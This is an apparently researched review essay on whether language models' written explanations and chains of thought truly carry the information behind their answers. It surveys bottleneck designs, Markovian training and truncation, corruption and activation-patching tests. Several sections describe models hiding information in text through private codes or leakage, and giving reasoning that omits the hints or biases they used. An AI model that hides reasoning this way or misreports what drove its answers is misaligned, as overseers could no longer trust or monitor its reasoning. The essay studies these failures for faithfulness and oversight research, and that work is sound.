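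The penalty reduced leakage much less on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell by only about one percentage point, even at the strictest setting. On bird photographs it fell from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, with overlapping error margins, and accuracy dropped by 4.1 points. Removing all the extra information from varied images remains difficult, according to the paper. The method's guarantee therefore depends on how closely training meets the requirement, and nobody can check this directly for features they haven't thought to label.

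### Is some leakage useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the common view that builders should eliminate leakage. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that must tell reptiles from other animals without the concept "scales" will either be inaccurate or get the information some other way. He calls leakage "benign" if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts, and he proposes training models to keep leakage benign.

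He also argues that leakage isn't the reason explanations are incomplete, because when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That isn't quite right for a strict bottleneck. Without "scales" on the list, such a model will make more mistakes, but a reader can still see everything its predictions were based on. A leaky model may get more reptiles right by using information the reader can't see.

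Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the bottleneck is for. If it is meant to let experts supply corrections, it may be enough that the model is accurate and responds properly to them. But someone contesting a decision could object to the information that the scores carry unread. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a model might learn harmful shortcuts through leakage, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks and does not address it.

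### What remains in text

A caption that names the class openly reveals the label, but other cues are harder to see. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on film reviews, the positions of the selected words alone partly predicted the label. The length of an explanation or the order of its points could also help predict the label. More generally, a language model can encode information in text without readers noticing.

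Cagliyan and colleagues describe their Caption Bottleneck Models as "leakage-free by construction". This is correct if leakage means that pixels or image embeddings reach the predictor, because the classifier receives only words. Freezing the describer also prevents it from developing a private code with the classifier in its captions, since it never learns from the labels or the classifier's errors.

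Their comparison of this with independent training on yes-or-no concepts doesn't hold, because an independently trained predictor learns from true concept values, whereas their classifier learns from the describer's own captions. That is sequential training, and in the odd-or-even experiment a predictor learned to exploit a describer that had never seen the labels. Words are less finely graded than probabilities, but there are many more of them, and the classifier can use any habit of wording that correlates with a class.

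Censoring removes the most obvious cues, but only those on the program's list. A caption for a photograph of a dish might still mention the dish's country of origin or an ingredient that isn't visible. The number of times the replacement phrase "the object" appears in a caption could also be a clue to the class, if the describer names some classes more readily than others.

The describer may also recognise the object and write a stock description of it, which remains even after the object's name is deleted. Captions did best relative to the concept systems on food. This could be because the describer recognised the dishes and listed their usual ingredients, or because the ingredients were easy to see.

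The paper's main experiments measure accuracy, the quality of the extracted phrases and the effect of adding phrases to captions. They don't test whether the censored wording still reveals the class. One test would be to delete all the descriptive words and train a classifier on what remains. If it did much better than guessing, the form of the captions would be revealing the class. Another test would be to ask people whether each detail in a caption is visible in its photograph.

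Freezing the describer prevents it from learning which details matter for the task, and censoring its captions can remove legitimate evidence. For example, a program that deletes the class name "orange" from every caption may also delete the word where it describes the colour of a pumpkin.

Leakage can be checked without changing the system by giving the same captions to a language model from another family, one that has never trained on this describer's output, and having it predict the label. That model would have to rely on what the words ordinarily mean, so if it reached the same answer, the readable content would probably be sufficient. The check requires an extra model and more computation, and it can't show that the original predictor used that content. Two models trained on much of the same web text may also share associations that a human reader doesn't. If the second model fails,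 the cause could be leakage in the original system, or that the second model has learned less about birds.

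## How can a language model be made to answer from its written reasoning alone?

A language model usually still has the question available when it writes its answer, so it can answer without using its written reasoning. Builders can prevent this by making the answer depend on the reasoning alone.

### Selected passages and programs

Jain and colleagues' 2020 system classified documents from selected passages and lost little accuracy on long ones. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the system's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds.

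| Task | Text kept | Full text | Best passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Checking answers against a text | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The largest loss was on single sentences. These average 17 words, so keeping 20 percent leaves only three or four.

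People who saw only an unbroken passage selected by the system also labelled 92 percent of 100 film reviews correctly. But they labelled 84 percent correctly from random passages of the same length, so almost any third of a review tends to show whether the reviewer liked the film. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the system found the decisive words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their design explains neither why the system selected a passage nor how the classifier uses it.

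A passage can only repeat what the document contains, so it is not enough when the answer needs a calculation. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a program, which ordinary software then ran. In one question, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. The model wrote one line that set Rob's time to 2 × 60 minutes and another that doubled it and added 40. A Python interpreter returned the right answer, 280 minutes. An ordinary chain of thought mixed up hours and minutes and gave 120.

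Anyone who can read the program can follow every step from it to the answer, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the question to the program remains opaque. The programs also contain comments in plain English. A reader who doesn't know Python would depend on these comments, but the interpreter ignores them, so editing one wouldn't change the answer.

Lyu and colleagues used Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, running the programs it wrote gave 72.3 percent accuracy, against 63.3 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points when the language model had to work out the answer itself after writing the program, so a text that is sufficient for one predictor may not be sufficient for another.

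Programs did worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, where they scored 63.0 percent against 72.5. The program can only combine facts that the language model supplies, and the interpreter runs it whether or not those facts are true. Human judges found the reasoning fully correct for only 66.7 percent of the right answers, although some of their objections were mistaken. The model once correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning placed Afghanistan and India inside Pakistan.

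Researchers still use this design. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a language model writes code for a logic solver and uses any error messages to repair it until the code runs or time runs out. The paper describes the output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment. That description holds for the problem as translated, but the repair loop can't catch code that runs without error and misstates the question.

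### Training with the question removed

Viteri and colleagues keep the reasoning in ordinary language and use a language model for both steps. They call their method Markovian training, after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Here the current state is the written reasoning. For each question, training works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed length. For GSM8K the limit is 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
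2. The training program removes the question.
3. The same model reads the reasoning and gives a probability to the correct answer.

The reward compares this probability with what a frozen copy of the original model achieves using its own reasoning:

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

π is the probability given by the model in training, and the primes mark the frozen copy. If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. If both give it 0.2, the reward is zero.

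One GSM8K question says that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and asks for the difference. The frozen model wrote the equation 10x = 120 but got no further. After training, the model restated both facts, divided 120 by 10 to get 12, and subtracted 12 from 120 to get the answer, 108. Because the facts are restated, a reader can check the calculation without the question. But if the model had misread the question, its text could be consistent and still wrong, and a reader who saw only the text could not tell.

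As with the Explanation Bottleneck Models for images, training can't pass corrections back through separate words in the usual way. So Viteri and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several texts and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

Suppose the model writes four texts for one question, and they lead it to assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the correct answer. With a baseline of 0.2, the rewards are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The training program subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives scores of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the texts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

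In the published algorithm, all the texts in a group share the same baseline, so subtracting the group's average cancels it. The baseline makes the reported reward easier to interpret but doesn't affect what the model learns from these scores.

For each text, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

L = −A ln u(reasoning | question) − A + 0.1 D_KL(u ‖ u′)

Here A is the text's score, and u and u′ give the probabilities that the model in training and the frozen copy, respectively, will write each possible text. The first term treats A as a fixed number and changes how likely the model is to write the text. The second changes how the model reads the text, so that a good text leads to the correct answer more reliably. The last term penalises the model for writing differently from the frozen copy, which keeps the reasoning close to ordinary language.

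The penalty is meant to discourage private codes, but it can't rule them out, because a code that made the answer much more likely could gain more than it loses to the penalty. The text may also state the answer, as it does in the frog example, so the second step only has to copy a number. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model still needs the text to work out the answer, because it can't reliably solve a hard problem just by reading the question.

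That argument is convincing for their arithmetic task, adding fifteen numbers. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the model may recognise the answer at once and then write a justification for it, and it would be weaker for a larger model that can solve more problems without written working. Viteri and colleagues claim only sufficiency, not mirroring. They concede that the model could work out the answer first, but they think the penalty and the length limit make this unlikely.

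### How much accuracy does this cost?

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a model with the same settings, but let it see the question when it answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

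| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The average difference is 3.6 points, but removing the question lowered the MMLU score by 13.2 points. The differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and addition are within the margins of error. On GSM8K the difference is 6.2 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

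Performance may drop most on MMLU because the details of its questions are hard to fit into 150 tokens along with the reasoning, although no experiment tested this. If the reasoning text leaves out an answer option, a model that sees only this text can't compare that option with the others.

Some of the loss may come from the training recipe rather than the missing question. Two variants of the recipe that also removed the question scored 61.6 and 62.2 percent on GSM8K, close to the matched model's 63.3. But they reached only 76 and 81 percent on addition, so neither was better overall. The matched model might also have improved with a different recipe.

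The large gains over the untrained model also need careful interpretation, because training partly teaches the model to reach an answer within the 150-token limit. This is useful but isn't the same as reasoning better. In the printed example for addition, the untrained model used all 150 tokens on general advice about how to add numbers and never gave a total.

The method also worked less evenly on another model, Qwen3 4B. Its score rose from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K and from 39.8 to 85.0 percent on ARC-Challenge, but only from zero to 0.5 percent on addition, where Llama reached 98 percent.

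### Does corrupting the reasoning change the answer?

Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning by damaging its text. They deleted random words, cut off the beginning, cut off the end, replaced characters, or replaced digits, each at five levels of severity. They then compared how much accuracy each model lost.

| Test | Extra accuracy lost by the reasoning-only model (percentage points) |
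|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 4.4 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | −1.5 |

They found a similar pattern on Wikipedia articles. The model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote a 50-token text and then predicted the next 100 tokens. The reasoning-only model was again more sensitive to damage, and the gap grew as the damage became more severe.

Viteri and colleagues take these results as evidence that the reasoning-only model relies more on its text. But the matched model should resist damage to the text better because it still receives the question. With the whole text deleted, the matched model can try to answer from the question, while the reasoning-only model has nothing to answer from. The comparison therefore can't separate how strongly a model uses its reasoning from how well it can do without it.

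Addition was the exception. Both models scored about 98 percent with undamaged text, and replacing a fifth of the characters made them lose roughly half of their correct answers. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the matched model may have had trouble with the conflict between the correct numbers in the question and the garbled written steps. A simpler explanation is that seeing the fifteen numbers doesn't help a model much if it can't add them without written steps. The 1.5-point difference between the models is also small enough to be chance.

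Models can often answer science questions directly, so if they fall back on the question, ARC-Challenge should show a large gap. It does, but MMLU, which also consists of multiple-choice questions, had one of the smallest gaps.

### Can other models use the reasoning?

If the reasoning contained a private code, it should help a different model less. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's texts for GSM8K to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. As training went on, the texts made the correct answer more likely for all three models as well as for Llama. Llama could also use Mistral's texts about Wikipedia articles.

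Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the useful information must be in ordinary language. That is reasonable for the answer but less so for the working, because a text that ends by stating the answer would help GPT-2 even if it could follow none of the working. A partly readable text could also contain extra information in a code that only Llama can use. Viteri and colleagues did not test whether people could follow the reasoning, which they leave to future work.

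No test of Markovian training on a model larger than eight billion parameters appears to have been published. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) has a similar name and studies models with up to 120 billion parameters, but it aims to reduce the computation needed for long reasoning, not to make the answer depend on readable text alone. Its models reason in fixed-size chunks, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of with its square.

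### Summaries of what a student knows

A text that must be used to answer many questions can't just state one answer. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) use a describer that reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows. A predictor then receives the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly.

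The predictor receives the new question directly, but its only information about the student comes from the summary. The describer writes the summary without access to the later questions, so it can't include a prediction for each one.

The tests used simulated students, whose knowledge the team had set in advance, and real students' answers to mathematics questions. One simulated student could add, subtract and multiply but not divide, and made mistakes with the number 6, carrying and negative numbers. A conventional model gave the student scores of 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The summary described trouble with negative results and with multiplying by 6 or 7. This was more informative than the scores, but it wrongly included 7 and left out the problem with carrying.

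The table shows the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct when it reads the summary and when it reads the student's full history. Eedi is one of the collections of real answers.

| Model | Simulated, full history | Simulated, summary | Eedi, full history | Eedi, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 61 | 35 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |
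| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 78 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |

Accuracy with a summary was more than two points lower than with direct prediction in five of the fourteen comparisons, although Berthon and van der Schaar write that it typically stays within 2 percent and often exceeds it. On Eedi, students answered about 68 percent of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted that the student would answer correctly would do about as well as GPT-5 with a summary.

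The 16-point gain for Gemma 3 12B on simulated students is surprising, since a summary can't contain more information about a student than the full history. Another measure suggests an explanation. Given one question that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, the probability that the model rated the first as more likely to be right was 0.96 with the full history and 0.85 with the summary. The model distinguished the questions better with the full history, but it must have drawn the line between "right" and "wrong" in a poor place. With the summary, it had less information but drew the line in a better place.

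Longer summaries reduced the loss. In one example from Berthon and van der Schaar, GPT-4o summarized a real student's history at three lengths. Two of four predictions were wrong with the 128-token summary, but all four were right with 256 or 512 tokens. The longest summary listed specific weaknesses, such as multiplying two decimals. However, longer summaries take more time to read, and a long enough one could simply copy the student's history.

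The team paired GPT-4o with weaker models on the simulated students to find out which of the two parts matters more. GPT-4o scored 80.9 percent when used for both parts.

| Weaker model | GPT-4o writes, weaker model predicts | Weaker model writes, GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.5 | 64.9 |

Every pair did better with GPT-4o as the describer. The reported advantage was 5 to 10 percent, although with Gemma it was only two points. When the team gave GPT-4o a perfect summary of each simulated student, its predictions were 98 percent accurate, so most of the lost accuracy comes from writing the summary. The same was true of Bucher and colleagues' image system, which did much better with human captions and dialogues than with generated ones.

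Berthon and van der Schaar also trained a describer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of 20 unseen questions on which a frozen predictor made the right prediction. For simulated students with at least three misconceptions, accuracy rose from 74 to 82 percent, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the trained describer's summaries as closer to the students' true knowledge. But training did not significantly improve how well the summaries identified misconceptions or reduce how often they included invented ones. The reward depends only on predicting which questions a student will get wrong, and a summary can help with that without giving the right reason.

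## Does an ordinary chain of thought act as a bottleneck?

An ordinary chain of thought isn't a bottleneck, because the question keeps a direct path to the answer. Current language models are mostly transformers, which compute each new word from the internal states of the words before it, including the words of the question. The formula that Yu and colleagues use for a chain of thought includes this path. In simplified form, the probability of an answer a to a question q is

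P(a | q) = Σₛ P(s | q) P(a | s, q)

where the sum covers every reasoning text s that the model might write. In a bottleneck, the last term would be P(a | s).

Information about the question can also reach the answer by a less obvious path, through the internal states of the reasoning. When the model writes "12", it computes the internal state for that word with access to the question, so the state can carry information about the question that the word doesn't. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a design that closes the first path but leaves this one open. The model receives a position in the board game Go, writes an explanation, and then makes a claim about the position. While writing the claim, it can use the internal states of the explanation but not those of the board. The paper describes bypassing the explanation as structurally impossible, but the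 explanation's internal states were computed from the board, so they could pass on details that its words omit. Markovian training avoids this problem because the model processes its text again with the question removed.

A model that can bypass its written reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. Its answer can depend on that reasoning heavily, slightly or not at all, and researchers have to measure how much.

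*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes two well-known 2023 studies of chain of thought. In one, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found similar omissions in newer models trained to reason, which mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. These omissions show that the text is incomplete, but not whether the answer depends on it. The other 2023 study, by Lanham and colleagues, tested dependence more directly by making models answer early and by removing steps. Cutting or corrupting the text could lower accuracy, which suggested that some of it affected the answer. Later work has examined which parts of the text matter and whether such tests measure what they seem to.

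### Cutting the reasoning short

In a truncation test, the experimenter stops the reasoning partway and asks for an answer. If the model already gives the answer it would have given at the end, it didn't need the rest of the reasoning to get there. The test can't show that the model used the reasoning it had already written, because the model still has the question and could be answering from that alone.

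In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its current answer at each cut. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence most. If confidence is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 after four successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

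The change was usually abrupt. In 3,119 texts from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The answer had settled by then, but much of the later text still contains hedging and repeated checks.

The text before the boundary was useful. Sometimes the model first became confident in a different answer and later abandoned it, and these texts were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. However, Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model answered correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so we can't tell from their sample how often models need the text in ordinary use.

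Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran a similar test on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 2 percent correctly when stopped after its first step, 14 percent after the second, 27 percent after the third, and 56 percent when it finished. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could already answer only 3.5 percent after the first step. A 7-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

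These answers formed more gradually than those in Scalena and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that short solutions to school problems consist mostly of calculation, while models trained for long reasoning often keep checking an answer after reaching it.

### Corrupting the steps

Another test is to change part of the text and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the text has some influence on the answer, but perhaps not through the reasoning it expresses.

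Garcia shows how easily a model's reliance on a stated answer can be mistaken for reliance on the calculation. GSM8K's written solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When he corrupted the final third of each solution, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. After he removed the line that stated the answer, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, which suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the last steps of the calculation.

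He then varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 300 problems per condition for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

When the correct answer was stated, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most five points. Garcia concludes that the stated answer matters far more than the reasoning. But the reasoning still has an effect. When the stated answer was wrong (the last two rows), correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger one.

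The stated answer had almost no effect on a larger model. When correct reasoning was followed by a wrong stated answer, Qwen 2.5-32B gave that answer only 1 percent of the time. It was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when it had only the question, so it must have obtained many answers from the reasoning steps. Garcia reports that the 7-billion-parameter version followed the wrong answer every time, but that test used a more strongly worded final line. When tested on the same problems as the larger model, the smaller one followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time. This fell to 2 percent when the wrong answer was moved to a heading above the question.

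Most of these tests gave the model a finished solution that it hadn't written. Repeating a clearly stated answer is sensible in that case, and doesn't show how the model would have solved the problem itself. Garcia did repeat the conflict test with solutions that Qwen 2.5-3B had written, and the model followed the wrong answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the supplied solutions. Even then, the model was reading a completed text. His truncation test shows that the steps mattered while the model was writing a solution.

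Garcia recommends that anyone running a corruption test first check that the model does much better with the text than with the question alone. Garcia also recommends recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately.

The same problem may affect a corruption test by Scalena and colleagues. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems, before or after the commitment boundary. With 20 percent of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of cases when the changes came before the boundary and 95 percent when they came after. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

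They take this as evidence that the later text has little or no influence. But changing half the numbers in it altered 28 percent of the answers, perhaps partly because some of those numbers stated the answer. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had any intact reasoning left. It still had the earlier reasoning when the team changed the later numbers, but it had none when they changed the earlier numbers, because they also deleted everything after the boundary.

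### Swapping in another text

An experimenter can also replace the reasoning with coherent text that supports a different answer. If the model follows the new text, that text can override what the model would otherwise have taken from its input. This is a stronger intervention than changing a few numbers, because the new text doesn't contradict itself.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tried this with CapImagine, a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, it writes descriptions of what it would see if it zoomed in on or marked parts of the image. The team had another language model rewrite these descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, and from 74.1 to 24.0 percent on a similar test called HR-Bench-4K.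 The image was still available, but the model usually followed the text.

They compared this with models that reason in latent tokens, which are internal vectors that a model feeds back to itself instead of words. When they replaced all the latent tokens in a model called Monet with the same vector, its scores on three tests changed by at most one point. They conclude that text has a much stronger causal influence on the answer than latent tokens do.

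The comparison isn't like for like, because the team made the text misleading but made the latent tokens uninformative. This matters because a model can be very sensitive to misleading changes in text that it hardly needs. When the team trained a version of CapImagine with a single placeholder in place of each description, it scored 82.7 percent on V* and 74.1 percent on HR-Bench-4K. The descriptions therefore added about three points on one test and nothing on the other, although misleading descriptions lowered both scores by more than 50 points.

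Ananthula and Kumarappan used swaps to study explanations of mathematical proofs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on short proofs that a program had accepted or rejected, and trained a simple classifier to predict the program's verdict from the average of GPT-2's internal states over the explanation. For the swap, they paired correct proofs with explanations of why the proof fails, and faulty proofs with explanations of why it works.

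In 200 such examples, the classifier always followed the explanation and agreed with the proof only 1 percent of the time. The result was reversed when the classifier was trained on the internal states for the proof instead. This shows that each part of the text had its own clear signal. But the classifier was added to GPT-2 and received only the part chosen for it, so the result doesn't show which part GPT-2 would use when writing its own answer.

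Their experiment with computer code shows that a model's explanation can have little to do with the claim it accompanies. Given a sorting program, the model correctly labelled its running time as growing with the square of the input's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. A classifier could still recover the correct labels almost perfectly from the model's internal states for the explanation, so those states contained information that the words did not. The team had trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, which makes the failure less surprising. The result still confirms that text can be inaccurate even when the model's internal states contain the right information.

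### Replacing the internal states

The most direct test leaves the words unchanged and replaces the internal states that the model computed for them. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model twice, once on a question with reasoning and once without. In one layer at a time, they replace the states at the reasoning words with states from the run without reasoning. They measure how far this lowers the log-probability of a given answer. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen words outside the reasoning. The mediation score for a layer is

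M = max(0, D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control)

where each D is a drop in log-probability. If replacing the reasoning states causes a drop of 0.6 and the control a drop of 0.2, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The score is zero if the control causes at least as large a drop, or if both drops are negligible.

Across 20 GSM8K problems, the average score ranged from zero to 0.87, with five problems at zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues say that on these five, the model writes plausible reasoning but reaches the correct answer by an internal route.

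The experiment doesn't support that description. It used DialoGPT-large, a model built for conversation, and took both the reasoning and the answers from the dataset rather than from the model. Even on the most favourable of the five problems, the model gave the correct answer a probability of only about one in 4,000 from the question alone, so it is unlikely to have worked out the answer internally. A zero score here is better evidence that the model made little use of the supplied reasoning than that it had another way to reach the answer.

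The team also found scores near zero on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the prompts for that test contained no reasoning beyond the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the answers had little reasoning to depend on.

A model can also score zero when it does depend on its reasoning, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. It may read the reasoning in an early layer and move the information to other positions, so that replacing the reasoning states in later layers has no effect. Ananthula and Kumarappan observed this pattern in a small artificial task. When they had trained the model to link its explanation and its claim, replacing the explanation's internal states in the first layer changed the claim in 73 to 89 percent of cases. Replacing them in the last layer never changed it.

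Comparisons between models may be more informative than single scores. On 20 StrategyQA questions, Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082 and Phi-4 averaged 0.0065. Phi-4 is almost four times as large but lacks the same reasoning training. This fits the idea that training a model to reason makes it use the text more, but the sample is small, the models differ in other ways, and the text again came from the dataset.

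### When a problem needs many steps

There is a good argument that models must depend on their text for some problems. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it writes each word. In a puzzle about a long series of swaps between cups, each result depends on the one before, and there may be too many swaps to work through in one pass. Writing down intermediate results lets the model use them as input for the next step.

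Merrill and Sabharwal proved a version of this claim. As Garcia summarises it, a chain of thought lets transformers solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that certain circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers however long the input is. The proof shows what a chain of thought makes possible, but not that a given model uses its text in this way. Viteri and colleagues' test with fifteen numbers is a practical example, in which garbling the written steps did about as much damage when the model could still see the numbers as when it couldn't.

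A model's answer may also depend on writing some text first without depending on what that text says. Garcia cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler words gave models room for hidden computation. Corruption tests help separate the two kinds of dependence because they change what the text says without removing it.

To measure how a model's dependence on its chain of thought changes with difficulty, Jia and Mu altered one step in correct solutions, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, they collected 21,238 continuations from 7,691 solutions. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on each test in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

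| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For each model, altered steps led to more wrong answers on the tests it found harder. The DeepSeek model's low figure on MMLU fits this pattern, since MMLU was the easiest of the three tests for that model, although Jia and Mu treat it as an exception. Difficulty isn't the only influence, because the DeepSeek model followed far fewer errors than Llama at similar levels of accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that taught it to check its work.

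Some of the errors on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. In a random sample, two human annotators found that 24 percent of continuations followed the altered step, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The human figures were 15 percent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same but the differences between them were smaller.

A model can give a wrong answer after a step is altered even if it wasn't relying on a calculation. On MMLU, some alterations simply stated a wrong option with confidence. Gemma ended with a wrong answer in 7.5 percent of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7 percent on global facts, a subject that mostly tests recall. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it may give whatever answer the text supplies. Its answer would then depend on the text, but not because the problem needed many steps.

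Arithmetic is better evidence for the argument about steps. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers or operations, Gemma answered wrongly in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 percent on a set of longer calculations from BIG-Bench Hard. For Llama, the figures were about 12 and 78 percent. These changes did not have to include a final answer, so it is less likely that the models were simply repeating one.

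A correct answer after an altered step is also ambiguous, because the model wrote more text after the alteration and the answer may have depended on that text. Jia and Mu take the correct answer to mean that the written reasoning did not determine it, but the result shows only that the model could recover from an error in one step.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal states as the reasoning proceeds. They had a second language model read the same partial text and report whether it indicated an answer. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the second model could identify one from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level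 science questions, both improved gradually as the reasoning proceeded.

They compared the tests by measuring how differently the two accuracies rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two tests differed much less. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 percent on MMLU but only 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

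Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe did well from the start on the full DeepSeek-R1 but began near chance on a version with 1.5 billion parameters. A question that one model can answer from memory may require another to reason. However, an accurate early prediction from a probe shows only that the model's internal states already indicate the answer, not that later text couldn't have changed it.

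Results from Yu and colleagues' method for removing unnecessary steps seem to offer only limited support for the same pattern. The method shortened GSM8K solutions by more than two-thirds, but with the same Qwen models it cut the average solution to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 531 tokens to 512. The support is limited because the method shortens only solutions that reach the right answer, and just 16.7 percent of the AIME solutions originally did, so there may have been few to shorten.

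Scalena and colleagues found that how early an answer settled depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problem. Their sample excluded problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would hide part of the effect of difficulty. The results are compatible if difficulty largely determines whether a model needs to reason, and training affects how long it continues after reaching an answer.

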